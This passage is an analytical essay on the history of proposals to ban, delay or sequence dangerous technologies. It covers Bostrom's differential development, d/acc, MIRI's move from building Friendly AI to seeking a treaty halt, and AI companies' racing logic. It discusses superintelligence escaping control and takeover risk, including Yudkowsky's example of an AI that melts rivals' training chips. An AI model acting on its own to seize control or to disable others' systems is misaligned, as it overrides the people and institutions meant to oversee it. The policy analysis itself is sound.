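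More's moral objection to relinquishment was that ageing already kills everybody one at a time, and these technologies might stop it. He thought Joy's proposal made sense only if relinquishment was likely to work and would sacrifice little, and he denied both. He added that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the right choice, because he found "mere survival ethically and spiritually inadequate". Most people who make the exception for AI would agree with him about ageing but reject this last argument, because extinction would also end the search for knowledge.

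More considered the danger from genetic engineering insignificant compared with that from nanotechnology and runaway AI, and he asked for more work on ways to limit a superintelligence that had escaped control. He preferred that people protect themselves by absorbing the technology into their own bodies and organisations, so that there would be no separate race of machines to fight. This would work only if people merged with computers about as fast as the computers improved. Since then, AI has improved much faster than the technology for connecting it to brains.

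Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, was closer to Joy, and said he had helped bring these dangers to Joy's attention. He agreed that the machines were feasible and that some relinquishment was necessary, but disagreed about how much. He thought a ban on all nanotechnology would be hopeless, because the field is the result of thousands of unconnected projects making things smaller, and would drive the work underground, where terrorists might have a monopoly on the expertise.

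Kurzweil recommended "fine-grained" relinquishment instead. The Foresight Institute had proposed that engineers agree never to build machines that could copy themselves in a natural environment. In the broadcast architecture, a related design by the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, a machine holds no instructions for copying itself and has to fetch them from a secure central server.

The exception for AI is similarly fine-grained, since it rules out one kind of machine and leaves the rest of computing alone. But an engineer can look at the design of a tiny robot and see whether it carries its own copying instructions, while superintelligence is a level of ability that can't be identified from any single part of a design. A rule against it would therefore have to restrict something inspectors can measure, such as the computing power a company uses in training, so it would probably catch some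 harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones.

Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can work. He estimated that the harm they did was less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit from computers and networks, because an effective "immune system" had developed in response. He recognised that viruses rarely kill anyone, but argued that people would respond far more intensely to something that did. However, the makers of antivirus software could learn from one outbreak after another.

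### Bostrom's alternative

Bostrom started from a premise close to More's. He wrote that if a technology is feasible and would make a lot of money, people probably can't prevent others from developing it, and no ban on it would be completely effective. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but with robots that copy themselves in the wild, "even a single breach could be terminal".

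Nick Bostrom thought people could affect how quickly technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He argued that they should try to slow down the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, above all any that make other technologies safer. In biology, that would mean funding vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons as long as possible. In nanotechnology, it would mean deploying defences before many independent groups could launch an attack.

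Bostrom later called his first premise the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that this can't cover every possible machine, since there are far more possible designs than anyone has the resources to build. He thinks the claim about capabilities is what matters. If it is right, prohibition can only postpone a dangerous capability, and what matters most is what people have ready when it arrives.

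In the 2002 paper, Bostrom concluded that superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology. A superintelligence could advise on policy and greatly speed up work on nanotechnology, which would shorten the dangerous period when someone could build a destructive replicator but no one could stop it. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Bostrom noted that nanotechnology might still need to come first if the best route to superintelligence is uploading (copying a human brain into a computer), because it would make the copying much easier. Yudkowsky had also wanted AI first, and in 1999 he thought a nanotechnological war could come as early as 2003.

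Besides developing technologies in a safer order, Bostrom supported restricting them in some cases. He imagined a laboratory building the first assembler, a machine that could make almost anything atom by atom, when attack was much easier than defence. He thought countries should then temporarily limit the use of assemblers and monitor one another until defences were in place. If a country refused to join and persuasion failed, he thought the others should force it to. He considered even a decision to go ahead without adequate regulation an act of aggression, because of the risk it imposed on everyone else.

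This prohibition ends when a stated condition is met, and advocates describe a halt to AI in the same way. Bostrom's paper proposed an alternative to bans, but it also defended using force to uphold this prohibition, almost a quarter of a century before Yudkowsky talked of bombing data centres.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose people will eventually build both superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology, and either might kill everyone. Suppose also that nanotechnology has a 20% chance of doing so if it comes first, but only a 2% chance if a safe AI already exists to help with defence. The chance of surviving both technologies is the product of the chances of surviving each.

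| Order | Risk from AI | Risk from nanotechnology | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI first, with a fixed AI risk | 10% | 2% | 88.2% |
| Nanotechnology first, with a fixed AI risk | 10% | 20% | 72% |
| AI first, in a rush | 50% | 2% | 49% |
| Nanotechnology first, while AI waits | 10% | 20% | 72% |

The first two rows represent Bostrom's argument that if AI is equally dangerous whenever it arrives, it should come first, because then it can reduce the other risk. He wrote that people would have to face the dangers of superintelligence "at some point no matter what", and his argument did not count any safety gained by facing them later.

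The last two rows drop that assumption. Rushing gives researchers less time to learn how to make AI safe, so the risk rises to 50%, and letting nanotechnology come first is much better. With these numbers, AI should go first only if the risk of rushing it is below about 26.5%, where 0.98 × (1 − 0.265) is roughly 72%. The same principle can support a race to build superintelligence or a long delay, depending on an estimate that nobody knows how to make accurately.

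A third possibility is to hold back both technologies until AI is safer and then build AI first, which brings the chance of survival back up to 88.2%. Whether AI should come before nanotechnology and whether it should come soon are separate questions, and people who use Bostrom's argument to justify hurrying have answered only the first. Holding back two technologies is harder than holding back one, but nobody has yet built a self-copying machine of the kind Drexler described, so for now nanotechnology gives little reason to hurry.

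Engineered viruses might take its place in the argument. Sandberg describes a general version, in which people should move towards safe superintelligence cautiously but quickly because staying in the present vulnerable state carries some risk every year. He reports that people working on AI safety still widely dispute it. He also doubts one of its assumptions, because a superintelligence might be unable to handle some dangers and might introduce new ones. In that case, the 2% in the example would be too low. He notes that humans are superintelligent compared with most animals, and their own inventions still surprise them.

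### Differential technology development after 2002

Sandberg finds a precedent in the followers of the Chinese philosopher Mo Zi, who tried more than two thousand years ago to make aggressive war impractical by teaching cities how to withstand attacks. He distinguishes three kinds of modern technology that can make other technologies less dangerous. Safety technologies change the dangerous thing itself, as when the United States fitted nuclear weapons with coded locks. Defensive technologies reduce the harm without changing the dangerous thing, as vaccines do. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

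One of Sandberg's best examples is encryption. A powerful enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects bank accounts and private messages. Researchers began designing codes to withstand one long before anyone could build it, and the American standards agency published the first official ones in 2024. Sandberg thinks developing protective technology first works best in cases like this, where the threat is specific and the solution addresses it directly. He thinks it works much less well with general-purpose technologies, whose effects are too many and too mixed for anyone to foresee.

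The idea reached a wider academic audience through a paper that Sandberg wrote with Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher, and three others. The first version, *Differential technology development* (2022), called the idea a principle of responsible innovation and suggested that delaying technologies that increase risk might be beneficial. The revised version, published under the same title by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), more modestly called it "one lens" among others that people might use when governing technology, but went further by changing "delay" to "delay or halt".

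Sandbrink et al. (2024) kept that wording in the published article, *Risk-sensitive innovation*, but renamed the idea. Bostrom had presented choosing the order in which technologies are developed as what people can do when they can't effectively ban a technology. With stopping a technology among the tools, differential development no longer clearly excludes a ban on building superintelligence.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, popularised a version called "d/acc" in his 2023 essay "My techno-optimism". The name plays on "e/acc", the movement that wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin celebrated technology in general but argued that AI was different enough to deserve unusual care. He wanted more work on cleaner indoor air, early detection of epidemics, software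 that programmers can mathematically prove correct, and tools that help people check false claims. Unlike Bostrom's version, d/acc doesn't require anyone to decide which countries are responsible, because it helps whoever is under attack.

Defences of this kind help most against human attackers. An epidemic detector wouldn't stop a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone by some other means. In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin wrote that if superintelligence might arrive within a few years, before the defences were ready, he would try legal liability first. If that proved too weak, he suggested a way to cut the world's computing power for AI by 90 to 99% for a year or two, although his is the most decentralised version of the idea. Chips in large data centres would need new signatures from international bodies every week to keep running. Each signature would work for all the chips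 or for none, so nobody could shut down a rival's chips and keep their own running.

In 2026 the same reasoning appeared in narrower forms. In January, Sandberg compared AI with nuclear weapons and computer viruses, in effect asking how far protective technology could replace prohibition. OpenAI's September guidelines on safety cases apply the idea within a single company. This is much weaker than Bostrom's proposal, because a competitor can keep developing AI in the meantime.

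### Dual-use research

Differential development requires people to tell protective work from dangerous work. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can ever "separate the lions from the lambs". For example, the automated systems in DARPA's 2025 competition had to find planted flaws before they could repair them, and an attacker needs only the ability to find flaws.

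AI safety research can also speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a system's answers and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. Some of them hoped it would help align more powerful machines. It also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, and ChatGPT's success then drew enormous investment into AI. Paul Christiano, one of the method's main developers, has argued that it sped up AI only modestly. Even if he is right, anyone funding safety research has to consider whether a method for making AI obedient will also make companies want to build stronger AI sooner.

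People are also poor at predicting which side an invention will help. Sandberg recalls that Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, expected it to make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers used it to design stealth bombers. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos on the same problem. He thought people couldn't say whether cars had been good for society on balance, so they could hardly choose which future technologies to forgo.

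Dertouzos's point is an objection to choosing which technologies to develop first as well as to banning them, but he overstates it. People can know that seat belts make cars safer without deciding whether cars are good overall. Physicists could tell before building a nuclear bomb that it would be far more destructive than a chemical one, because nuclear reactions release much more energy. Sandberg thinks people often agree about what would make a technology safer even when they disagree about its overall value.

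Sandberg counts AI's general-purpose nature as a reason to expect the principle to work badly. Yet he also calls its application to AI "very clear", since powerful AI would probably be disastrous if it arrived before anyone knew how to make it safe. These views are compatible because it is easier to know that safety methods should come first than to know which research will produce them. Safety researchers have no measure of success comparable to the infection counts available to vaccine makers.

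### Competition

Speeding up protective technology is politically easier than slowing down dangerous technology. Researchers welcome new funding and resist losing it. One foundation can pay for a vaccine that everyone else has overlooked, but slowing a technology requires everyone who could develop it to hold back.

People who want to avoid a halt may hope that speeding up safety research will be enough. That depends on how far behind the research is and how much it can be sped up. Suppose a company could build a superintelligence in ten years, but researchers need twenty years to learn how to make one safe. If extra funding doubled their speed, they would finish just in time. If it made them only 25% faster, they would need sixteen years, and somebody would have to delay the superintelligence by six years. Extra funding often speeds up research less than people hope when nobody knows what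 to look for.

Sandberg's history of bans gives some idea of whether such a delay is possible. He finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority can decide. They tend to fail when people can develop it cheaply and in secret, when the rewards are large, or when many groups are involved. Countries easily banned human cloning because hardly anyone wanted it. The American government failed to stop the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s because anyone could copy the mathematics and code.

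Training the most powerful AI systems takes vast data centres that are hard to hide, which would make a ban easier to enforce, but several companies and at least two governments badly want these systems. The closest comparison is nuclear weapons, which governments have contained fairly well by controlling materials and putting political pressure on one another. AI would become harder to control if developers learned to train powerful systems on much less hardware.

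Competition also tempts each side to treat itself as the safe one. Bostrom wrote that technologies which help attackers and defenders equally improve security only if "countries we identify as responsible" develop them, because this widens the lead over potential enemies. A government that accepted this could describe almost any weapons programme as differential development. Its rivals would consider themselves responsible and do the same, and both sides would speed up their weapons development. Sandberg warns that differential development will fail wherever people see the situation as a contest that one side must lose.

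### Who decides the order

Bostrom noted in passing that how far people can affect the pace of technology depends "on how we define 'we'". Sandbrink and colleagues had particular decision-makers in mind, including governments that fund and regulate research, philanthropists and companies. All of them can change what gets built first, but only governments answer to the public, and not in every country.

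A single decision-maker could get the order wrong for everyone, but having many decision-makers creates a different danger, which Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas call the unilateralist's curse. Even if everyone means well, some will underestimate the risk, and the most optimistic will act. In the example above, rushing AI made sense only if the risk was below 26.5%. Suppose the risk is really 50%, and each of ten companies has an independent 10% chance of estimating it below 26.5%. The chance that at least one goes ahead is then 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

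Buterin wants to leave the acceleration of protective technology to many independent funders. A strong reason to do this is that if nine funders wrongly reject a good idea for a vaccine, the tenth can still pay for it. But having many decision-makers doesn't help to slow down dangerous technology, because one mistaken company can develop it before everyone is protected.

Sandberg concludes that people need better ways to coordinate, or at least to pool what they know before anyone acts. Sharing estimates would help companies that are honestly mistaken, but it would do less to stop a company that expects to profit from going first. Restraining that company would take an authority with power over it. More had already argued against Joy that relinquishment would lead to authoritarian control and still fail. His objection applies just as well to an authority that only decides when each technology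 may go ahead.

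## From building Friendly AI first to calling for a halt

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence before anybody else did. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and it asks governments to stop anyone from building one. It changed its plan several times in between, usually because Yudkowsky or his colleagues had revised their estimate of, for example, what a superintelligence would do by default or how long people would need to learn to control one.

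### Racing nanotechnology

The nanotechnology argument of 1997 or 1998 convinced Yudkowsky that humanity could go extinct, and he told himself that he must have been too attached to the benefits he expected from technology. But he kept his plan to build AI at full speed. In *Raised in Technophilia* he recalls deciding to go "full steam ahead on AI", now so that it would arrive before nanotechnology.

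In March 1999 he told the Extropians' mailing list that humanity had "no more than a 30% chance of making it, probably less". He expected a war with nanotechnological weapons before 2015. His realistic date for a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a person and improves its own design, was 2020. He wanted to speed up the AI so that it would arrive before the war. His most optimistic date for his own project was 2006.

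A list member called den Otter disagreed, and thought superintelligence was more dangerous than nanotechnology. He described nanotechnology as fairly dumb technology in the hands of fairly dumb people, and compared a superintelligence to God and those people to monkeys with fancy toys. He wanted to move to Mars. In 1999 he was already willing to sacrifice almost anything to delay the Singularity until he could become the superhuman mind himself.

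Yudkowsky answered within hours. If only one person could win, he wrote, den Otter's chance of being that person was one in six billion, and people would sabotage one another in the meantime. Upgrading a human brain would also take far more advanced nanotechnology than destroying the world would. A superintelligence might turn out to be kind, but self-replicating nanomachines never would. He concluded that people should build an AI "as fast as possible", almost regardless of the odds that it would be hostile.

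Yudkowsky's reasoning depends on the assumption that waiting wouldn't make a superintelligence more likely to be kind. Let *b* be the chance that it would be kind, and *w* the chance that a war kills everyone during the wait. Building at once gives a chance of survival of *b*. Waiting gives (1 − *w*) × *b*, which is smaller whatever *b* is. Waiting is better only if people can use the time to raise *b* enough to make up for the risk of war, and with *w* at 70% they would have to make it more than three times as large. In 1999 Yudkowsky didn't think they could raise it. He believed that if moral truths existed, a superintelligence would discover them and act on them, and that if none existed, nobody would lose anything of value by building one.

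*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out a practical plan with a target date of 2010, or preferably 2005. Volunteers would write the core of the AI in the open, as they had done with the Linux operating system. Companies would build an industry on it by selling tools that help programmers, and a nonprofit would pay for the final stage. Yudkowsky hoped that politicians and television would take no notice. If they did, he wanted supporters to oppose any attempt to regulate AI, and to evade any regulations that passed. At worst, the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China.

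The institute soon replaced the open project with a small private team. In October 2000 it guessed on its introductory web page that its AI would pass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, depending on funding. Yudkowsky's dates depended a good deal on his own involvement. In September 1999 he had given 2020 as the date by which other researchers might reach that point "if I'm not running things".

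The nanotechnological war that Yudkowsky forecast in 1999 never came. In 2022 Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, cited the forecast when he argued that people should defer less to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk. Yudkowsky disowns everything he wrote before 2002. That seems fair for his old ideas about an AI's goals, which he publicly gave up. It is less fair for his habit of making confident forecasts about machines that don't exist yet, because the case against superintelligence depends on such forecasts too. His best reply is that several rich companies are now trying to build the machine he is worried about, whereas nobody was trying to build nanotechnological weapons in 1999.

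### The discovery of 2002

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) described the features that would make an AI benevolent. But Yudkowsky still saw this as a precaution, because he wasn't sure a superintelligence could use up the universe making something as pointless as paperclips.

Yudkowsky recalls in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) that he changed his mind because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write. The story contained a device that forced particular outcomes to happen without thinking about them. He was used to contrasting natural selection with human intelligence, and the device gave him a third thing to compare with them. All three push the future into a narrow part of what is possible, and he called anything that does this an optimisation process.

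On this view, an AI consists of a model that predicts what each action would lead to and a ranking of the results. If someone changes the ranking, the AI will pursue a different goal just as competently. Nothing in the AI checks whether the ranking is a good one, so making the AI smarter doesn't improve its goal. When Yudkowsky re-examined his 1997 design, he saw that it would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose resources, such as computers with no programs to run and stored energy with no use.

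This removed the assumption behind the race. Because *b* was now close to zero for a carelessly built AI, hurrying was as hopeless as waiting, and people could improve their chances only by raising *b*.

A commenter called Roko objected that many minds don't maximise anything, and that committing to build one that does would be dangerous. He had a point about the design, since today's companies don't write a ranking of outcomes into their systems. But the worry still applies if training gives a system goals anyway.

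### Humanity's wishes as the target

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) divided the work on Friendly AI into three problems: keeping the machine's goal the same while it rewrote itself, choosing a good goal, and finding a way to specify goals that wouldn't automatically kill everyone. Yudkowsky considered the third the hardest. The machine that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces is an example of failing at it.

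Most of the paper is about which goal to give the machine. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. The machine would predict this and act where people's predicted wishes agreed.

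Agreement would depend on how strong and settled people's preferences were as well as how many people held them, so a strong, settled preference held by 10% might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. It would give less weight to positive advice from a version of humanity too advanced for living people to understand, but would still heed that version's warnings. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, it would call a programmer or shut itself down.

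Yudkowsky chose this roundabout goal because he didn't trust programmers, himself included, to write moral principles for everyone. He called them "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no bigger vote than anybody else, and pointed out that people who thought slavery was normal would have written it into their principles. Extrapolated humanity could use the machine to write its replacement or to get rid of it. On his mailing list in June 2004, Yudkowsky insisted that the machine wouldn't be a separate ruler trying to satisfy humanity, because humanity's combined decisions would determine its code.

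Nobody knows whether people's improved selves would agree about much. Yudkowsky accepted that the idea might be impossible or badly defined, and he noted that part of the paper had become obsolete two days after he wrote it. He also acknowledged a moral difficulty, that nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following someone's real wishes while that person protests. He thought a machine would deserve more trust, because human predictions are unreliable and humans enjoy interfering in other people's lives. But living people could not check the machine's prediction of what they would want if they were wiser, so they would have to trust that its builders had made no serious mistake.

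The plan also required the builders to finish before anyone else made a machine that merely improved itself. Yudkowsky expected this to get harder every year. More computing power helps people who try things blindly until something works, but he thought it didn't help with Friendliness at all. This belief made him hurry in 2004 and later led him to want limits on computing power.

### Karnofsky's criticism

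In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he co-directed, wouldn't recommend the institute. He asked readers to suppose that the institute had designed a superintelligence, found an apparently airtight argument that the machine was Friendly, and had a hundred of the world's cleverest and best-qualified people check the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%.

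His reason was that complex plans usually fail if people can't try them out and correct them. He quoted a comment about cryptography, where researchers have spent decades proving that codes are secure. Some of those proofs turn out to be wrong, and others are correct but use a bad definition of security. A proof of Friendliness could fail in the same ways, and nobody would have a chance to fix it.

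Karnofsky also thought the institute was wrong to aim for an agent rather than a tool. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it, whereas an agent would go on to drive the car. He thought a very intelligent tool would be much safer than even a carefully designed agent, and that people could use it to study the problem before anyone built an agent. In his view, the institute's work, if it affected the danger at all, would increase it by encouraging people to build agents.

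Finally, he put the odds at more than 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant. Programmers judged an assistant like Siri by how helpful it was, so they were already working on its intelligence and friendliness together.

Karnofsky doubted whether the institute was competent enough for such an ambitious project. A thief had taken $118,803 from it in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080. He also wondered whether its famous supporters shared its views, since Peter Thiel seemed to think that faster innovation was good in general. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, replied that the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never clearly answered. Yudkowsky defended the focus on agents. He argued that a tool clever enough to matter would propose plans its users couldn't check, so they would be in danger even if they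 carried out the plans themselves.

Karnofsky was right that powerful AI would come from useful software that companies improved step by step, with no theory of Friendliness. But he was too hopeful that AI would remain a tool. Companies turned their chatbots into agents within a few years because customers will pay more for a system that does the work than for one that describes it. He had considered that people might build agents in a race for power, but he thought they would ignore any theory of Friendliness because it would slow them down, so the sensible response would be security measures to stop them. This 2012 view was closer to what MIRI asks for today than MIRI's own plan was at the time.

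### Why the institute gave up its plan

The institute's theory progressed slowly. In 2016 its researchers published logical induction, a method that gives sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical claims. The work was admired, but the method needs far too much computing power to be practical, and it answers only one of many questions that a theory of safe superintelligence would raise. The institute started a different line of research in 2017, and in December 2020 it announced that this had largely failed.

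Meanwhile, deep learning was producing the most capable systems. In October 2017 DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. The institute had been trying to work out what goal to write into a machine, but a trained network offers no obvious place to write one. Researchers who find what works by using more and more computing power also closely resemble the blind experimenters Yudkowsky had warned about in 2004.

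The institute had a few dozen people and could no longer expect to finish a superintelligence before companies spending billions of dollars, so it reduced its ambitions. By 2017 its leaders hoped for a limited AI, just capable enough to end the period in which any careless project could destroy the world. Yudkowsky's usual example was a machine that melts the specialised chips used to train AI, wherever they are. He didn't propose actually doing this, but the example shows that he wanted to stop other AI developers some years before he asked governments to do it.

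On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky published "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". He wrote that humanity clearly wasn't going to solve alignment, and suggested that people work instead for a more dignified death, which meant improving the odds of survival even if they stayed terrible. He measured dignity in log odds. If *p* is the chance of survival, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit of dignity. Going from 1% to 2%, or from 50% to 67%, adds about one bit, while going from 50% to 51% adds about a seventeenth of a bit.

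This measure gives someone who thinks everyone will probably die a reason to still keep working, without pretending the odds are better. Yudkowsky also warned readers that desperation didn't justify unethical schemes. Because he published the post on April Fools' Day, people argued about how seriously he meant it.

### What the advocates ask for

ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Yudkowsky didn't sign it because he thought it asked for too little. A week later he called in TIME for an indefinite halt to building more capable AI.

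Yudkowsky wanted governments to end all large training runs everywhere, with no exceptions for armies, and to shut down the large clusters of chips used for them. Governments would cap the computing power that anyone could use to train a system, and lower the cap over the years as training became more efficient. They would track every advanced chip sold. They would also be prepared to use an airstrike to destroy a data centre that broke the rules, even in a country that hadn't signed the agreement, and to accept some risk of nuclear war. He would have liked to exempt AI trained only on biology, provided that it couldn't talk or plan, but was ready to drop the exemption if it complicated the agreement. He guessed that learning to make superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years.

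MIRI took up the same cause. Its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. He had "a glimmer of hope" that governments might act, because ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to discuss extinction. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described its leaders as relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to stop frontier AI "for a very long time". *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) said the objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier development worldwide. By December, according to a staff member replying to a post by Roko (2024), MIRI was doing much less alignment research than before and had set up a team to work on how an agreement could function.

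MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic about science and more optimistic about governments, but only compared with their earlier views. The new plan depended on both changes, because they would have had less need of governments if they still expected alignment research to succeed, and nothing left to try after giving up on research if they still thought an agreement impossible. One reader of Bourgon's update thought the plan would do more harm than good, because MIRI would probably fail in politics, which is still unknown, while discouraging people from technical research.

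In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares suggest requiring international monitoring of anyone who owns more than about eight of the best chips of 2024. They would also ban publishing research into more efficient ways of training AI, because better methods would make any limit on chips less effective.

In November 2025 MIRI's governance team drafted a treaty, "An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence". A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, around a twentieth of what GPT-4 probably took, and would monitor smaller projects. People could keep using existing AI systems. The team thought the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but acknowledged that governments didn't yet have the will to do so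 and that better training methods would weaken it.

### What would end the halt

Bourgon said two conditions must be met before the halt ends. Humanity's knowledge, and its "justified confidence about its understanding of relevant phenomena", must have changed drastically. People must also be able to secure the systems so that malicious or careless groups can't get them. The draft treaty describes the end of the halt more loosely, as the point when AI development can proceed without the risk of extinction, war between great powers or catastrophic misuse.

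Both conditions concern safety, which fits the claim that advocates of the exception object to building AI badly rather than to building it at all. But governments would struggle to tell when the condition about understanding had been met, because there is no test for a drastic change in knowledge and a company that wants to build has a reason to announce one early. Bourgon also doesn't make public agreement a condition. One reader of his update wanted a halt to last until there was global consensus to proceed and democratic acceptance of the remaining risk, and the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for strong public support.

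Some people support a halt and hope that it never ends. Another of Bourgon's readers wanted to wait until humanity had outgrown war and selfishness, which he expected to take between a century and forever, and he advised people who love technology to accept this. A third reader replied that there was an enormous middle ground between reckless acceleration and stagnation, and that people could stop work on general AI and still make progress on extending life and settling nearby space. All three readers could support the same treaty but would disagree about when to lift it.

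### Smarter humans

According to a footnote in Bourgon's update, MIRI's leaders, Yudkowsky and Soares, don't think people should attempt alignment at their present level of ability. They would rather enhance human intelligence, perhaps by uploading, and leave the problem to the smarter people who resulted. Enhancement isn't a formal condition for ending the halt, but they think it is the most likely way for humanity to gain the understanding of superintelligence that ending the halt requires. Their proposal therefore relies on enhancement, which also alarms many people.

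This affects how long a halt would have to last. Even if doctors could safely raise intelligence by editing embryos tomorrow, the children would need about twenty-five years to become researchers. Enhancing adults would be quicker, but nobody knows how to raise their intelligence enough. A reader of the update thought uploading was many decades away. He estimated that breeding much smarter people through several generations of embryo selection might take a century or two, and noted that these people would still think far more slowly than machines.

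Another reader asked why, in that case, MIRI didn't put its effort into enhancement now. If a halt turned out to be short or fragile, it would help to have trained researchers ready to use the time. He added that more capable AI could speed up the neuroscience that uploading needs, so a later halt might be better, but waiting too long would be fatal. Yudkowsky's exemption for biological AI partly answers this, because a system that knows only biology might help with enhancement and pose little risk of taking over.

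Some readers shared Yudkowsky's old worry about enhanced humans. One pointed out that even the nicest person, if uploaded and run for what would feel like millions of years, could accidentally kill everyone with a physics experiment. Another suggested uploading many people with different values and enhancing them all slowly, so that none became much more powerful than the others. This would probably reduce the danger of one person seizing control, but it would help less with accidents, since a group can also make a terrible mistake.

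### The companies that kept the old plan

Several AI companies still follow something like the institute's earlier plan. They expect somebody to build superintelligence and think it should be people who worry about safety. In a 2015 email to Elon Musk, which later became public through a lawsuit, Sam Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December.

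The institute helped some of these companies get started. DeepMind's founders met Thiel, who became one of their first investors, through the institute's annual conference in 2010. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by getting so many people interested in it. Some of those people evidently took his warning about the dangers as a reason to build it first.

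The companies dropped the idea of finishing the theory before building. "Core Views on AI Safety" (2023), published by Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, argued that researchers need access to the most capable models because some dangers appear only in them and some safety methods can be tested only on them. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025, had made much the same argument about trying things out. The company also allowed for the possibility that nobody can make advanced AI safe. In that case, it saw its job as gathering the evidence and raising the alarm so that the world could prevent dangerous AI.

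OpenAI's 2018 charter addressed the danger of a race by promising that OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project with compatible values, and start helping it, if that project came close to AGI first. But OpenAI would decide whether a rival qualified.

Yudkowsky had answered this kind of reasoning in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He noticed that researchers who said "others will beat you to the punch" could vividly imagine a rival's headlines or running out of venture capital, but he doubted that killing six billion people by mistake was as real to them. He may be right about some of them, but that doesn't refute their argument. His better argument was that a project can be the best one available and still kill everyone.

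How much good a careful company does by building superintelligence first depends on how much it lowers the risk. Suppose either a careless company or a careful one is certain to build it, and the probability that it kills everyone is 60% if the careless company does and 40% if the careful one does. The careful company then does a great deal of good by going first. If the probabilities are 99% and 98%, it achieves almost nothing, and may make things worse by causing everybody to hurry. The companies' history supports the worry about hurrying. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they didn't want Google to win, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed about safety, so each attempt to be more careful added a competitor.

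Competition has also affected their promises. In 2023 Anthropic pledged to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for its models. In February 2026 Semafor reported, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the reasoning that a careful company has to stay in front, but it means the company would be least willing to stop when the race was closest.

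### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (September 2026) reported that Altman agreed and promised to match this commitment, and that Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (September 2026).

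Amodei's proposal addresses the biggest weakness in the companies' older reasoning, since coordinated companies would have less reason to race. He would have them keep building more capable AI at a speed that safety work can keep up with, while MIRI would have them stop until that work is done. If Yudkowsky is right that the problem may take thirty years and smarter people to solve, a slower pace only postpones the disaster. But if the companies are right that they learn about safety mainly from stronger models, a complete halt would deprive researchers of much of their evidence.

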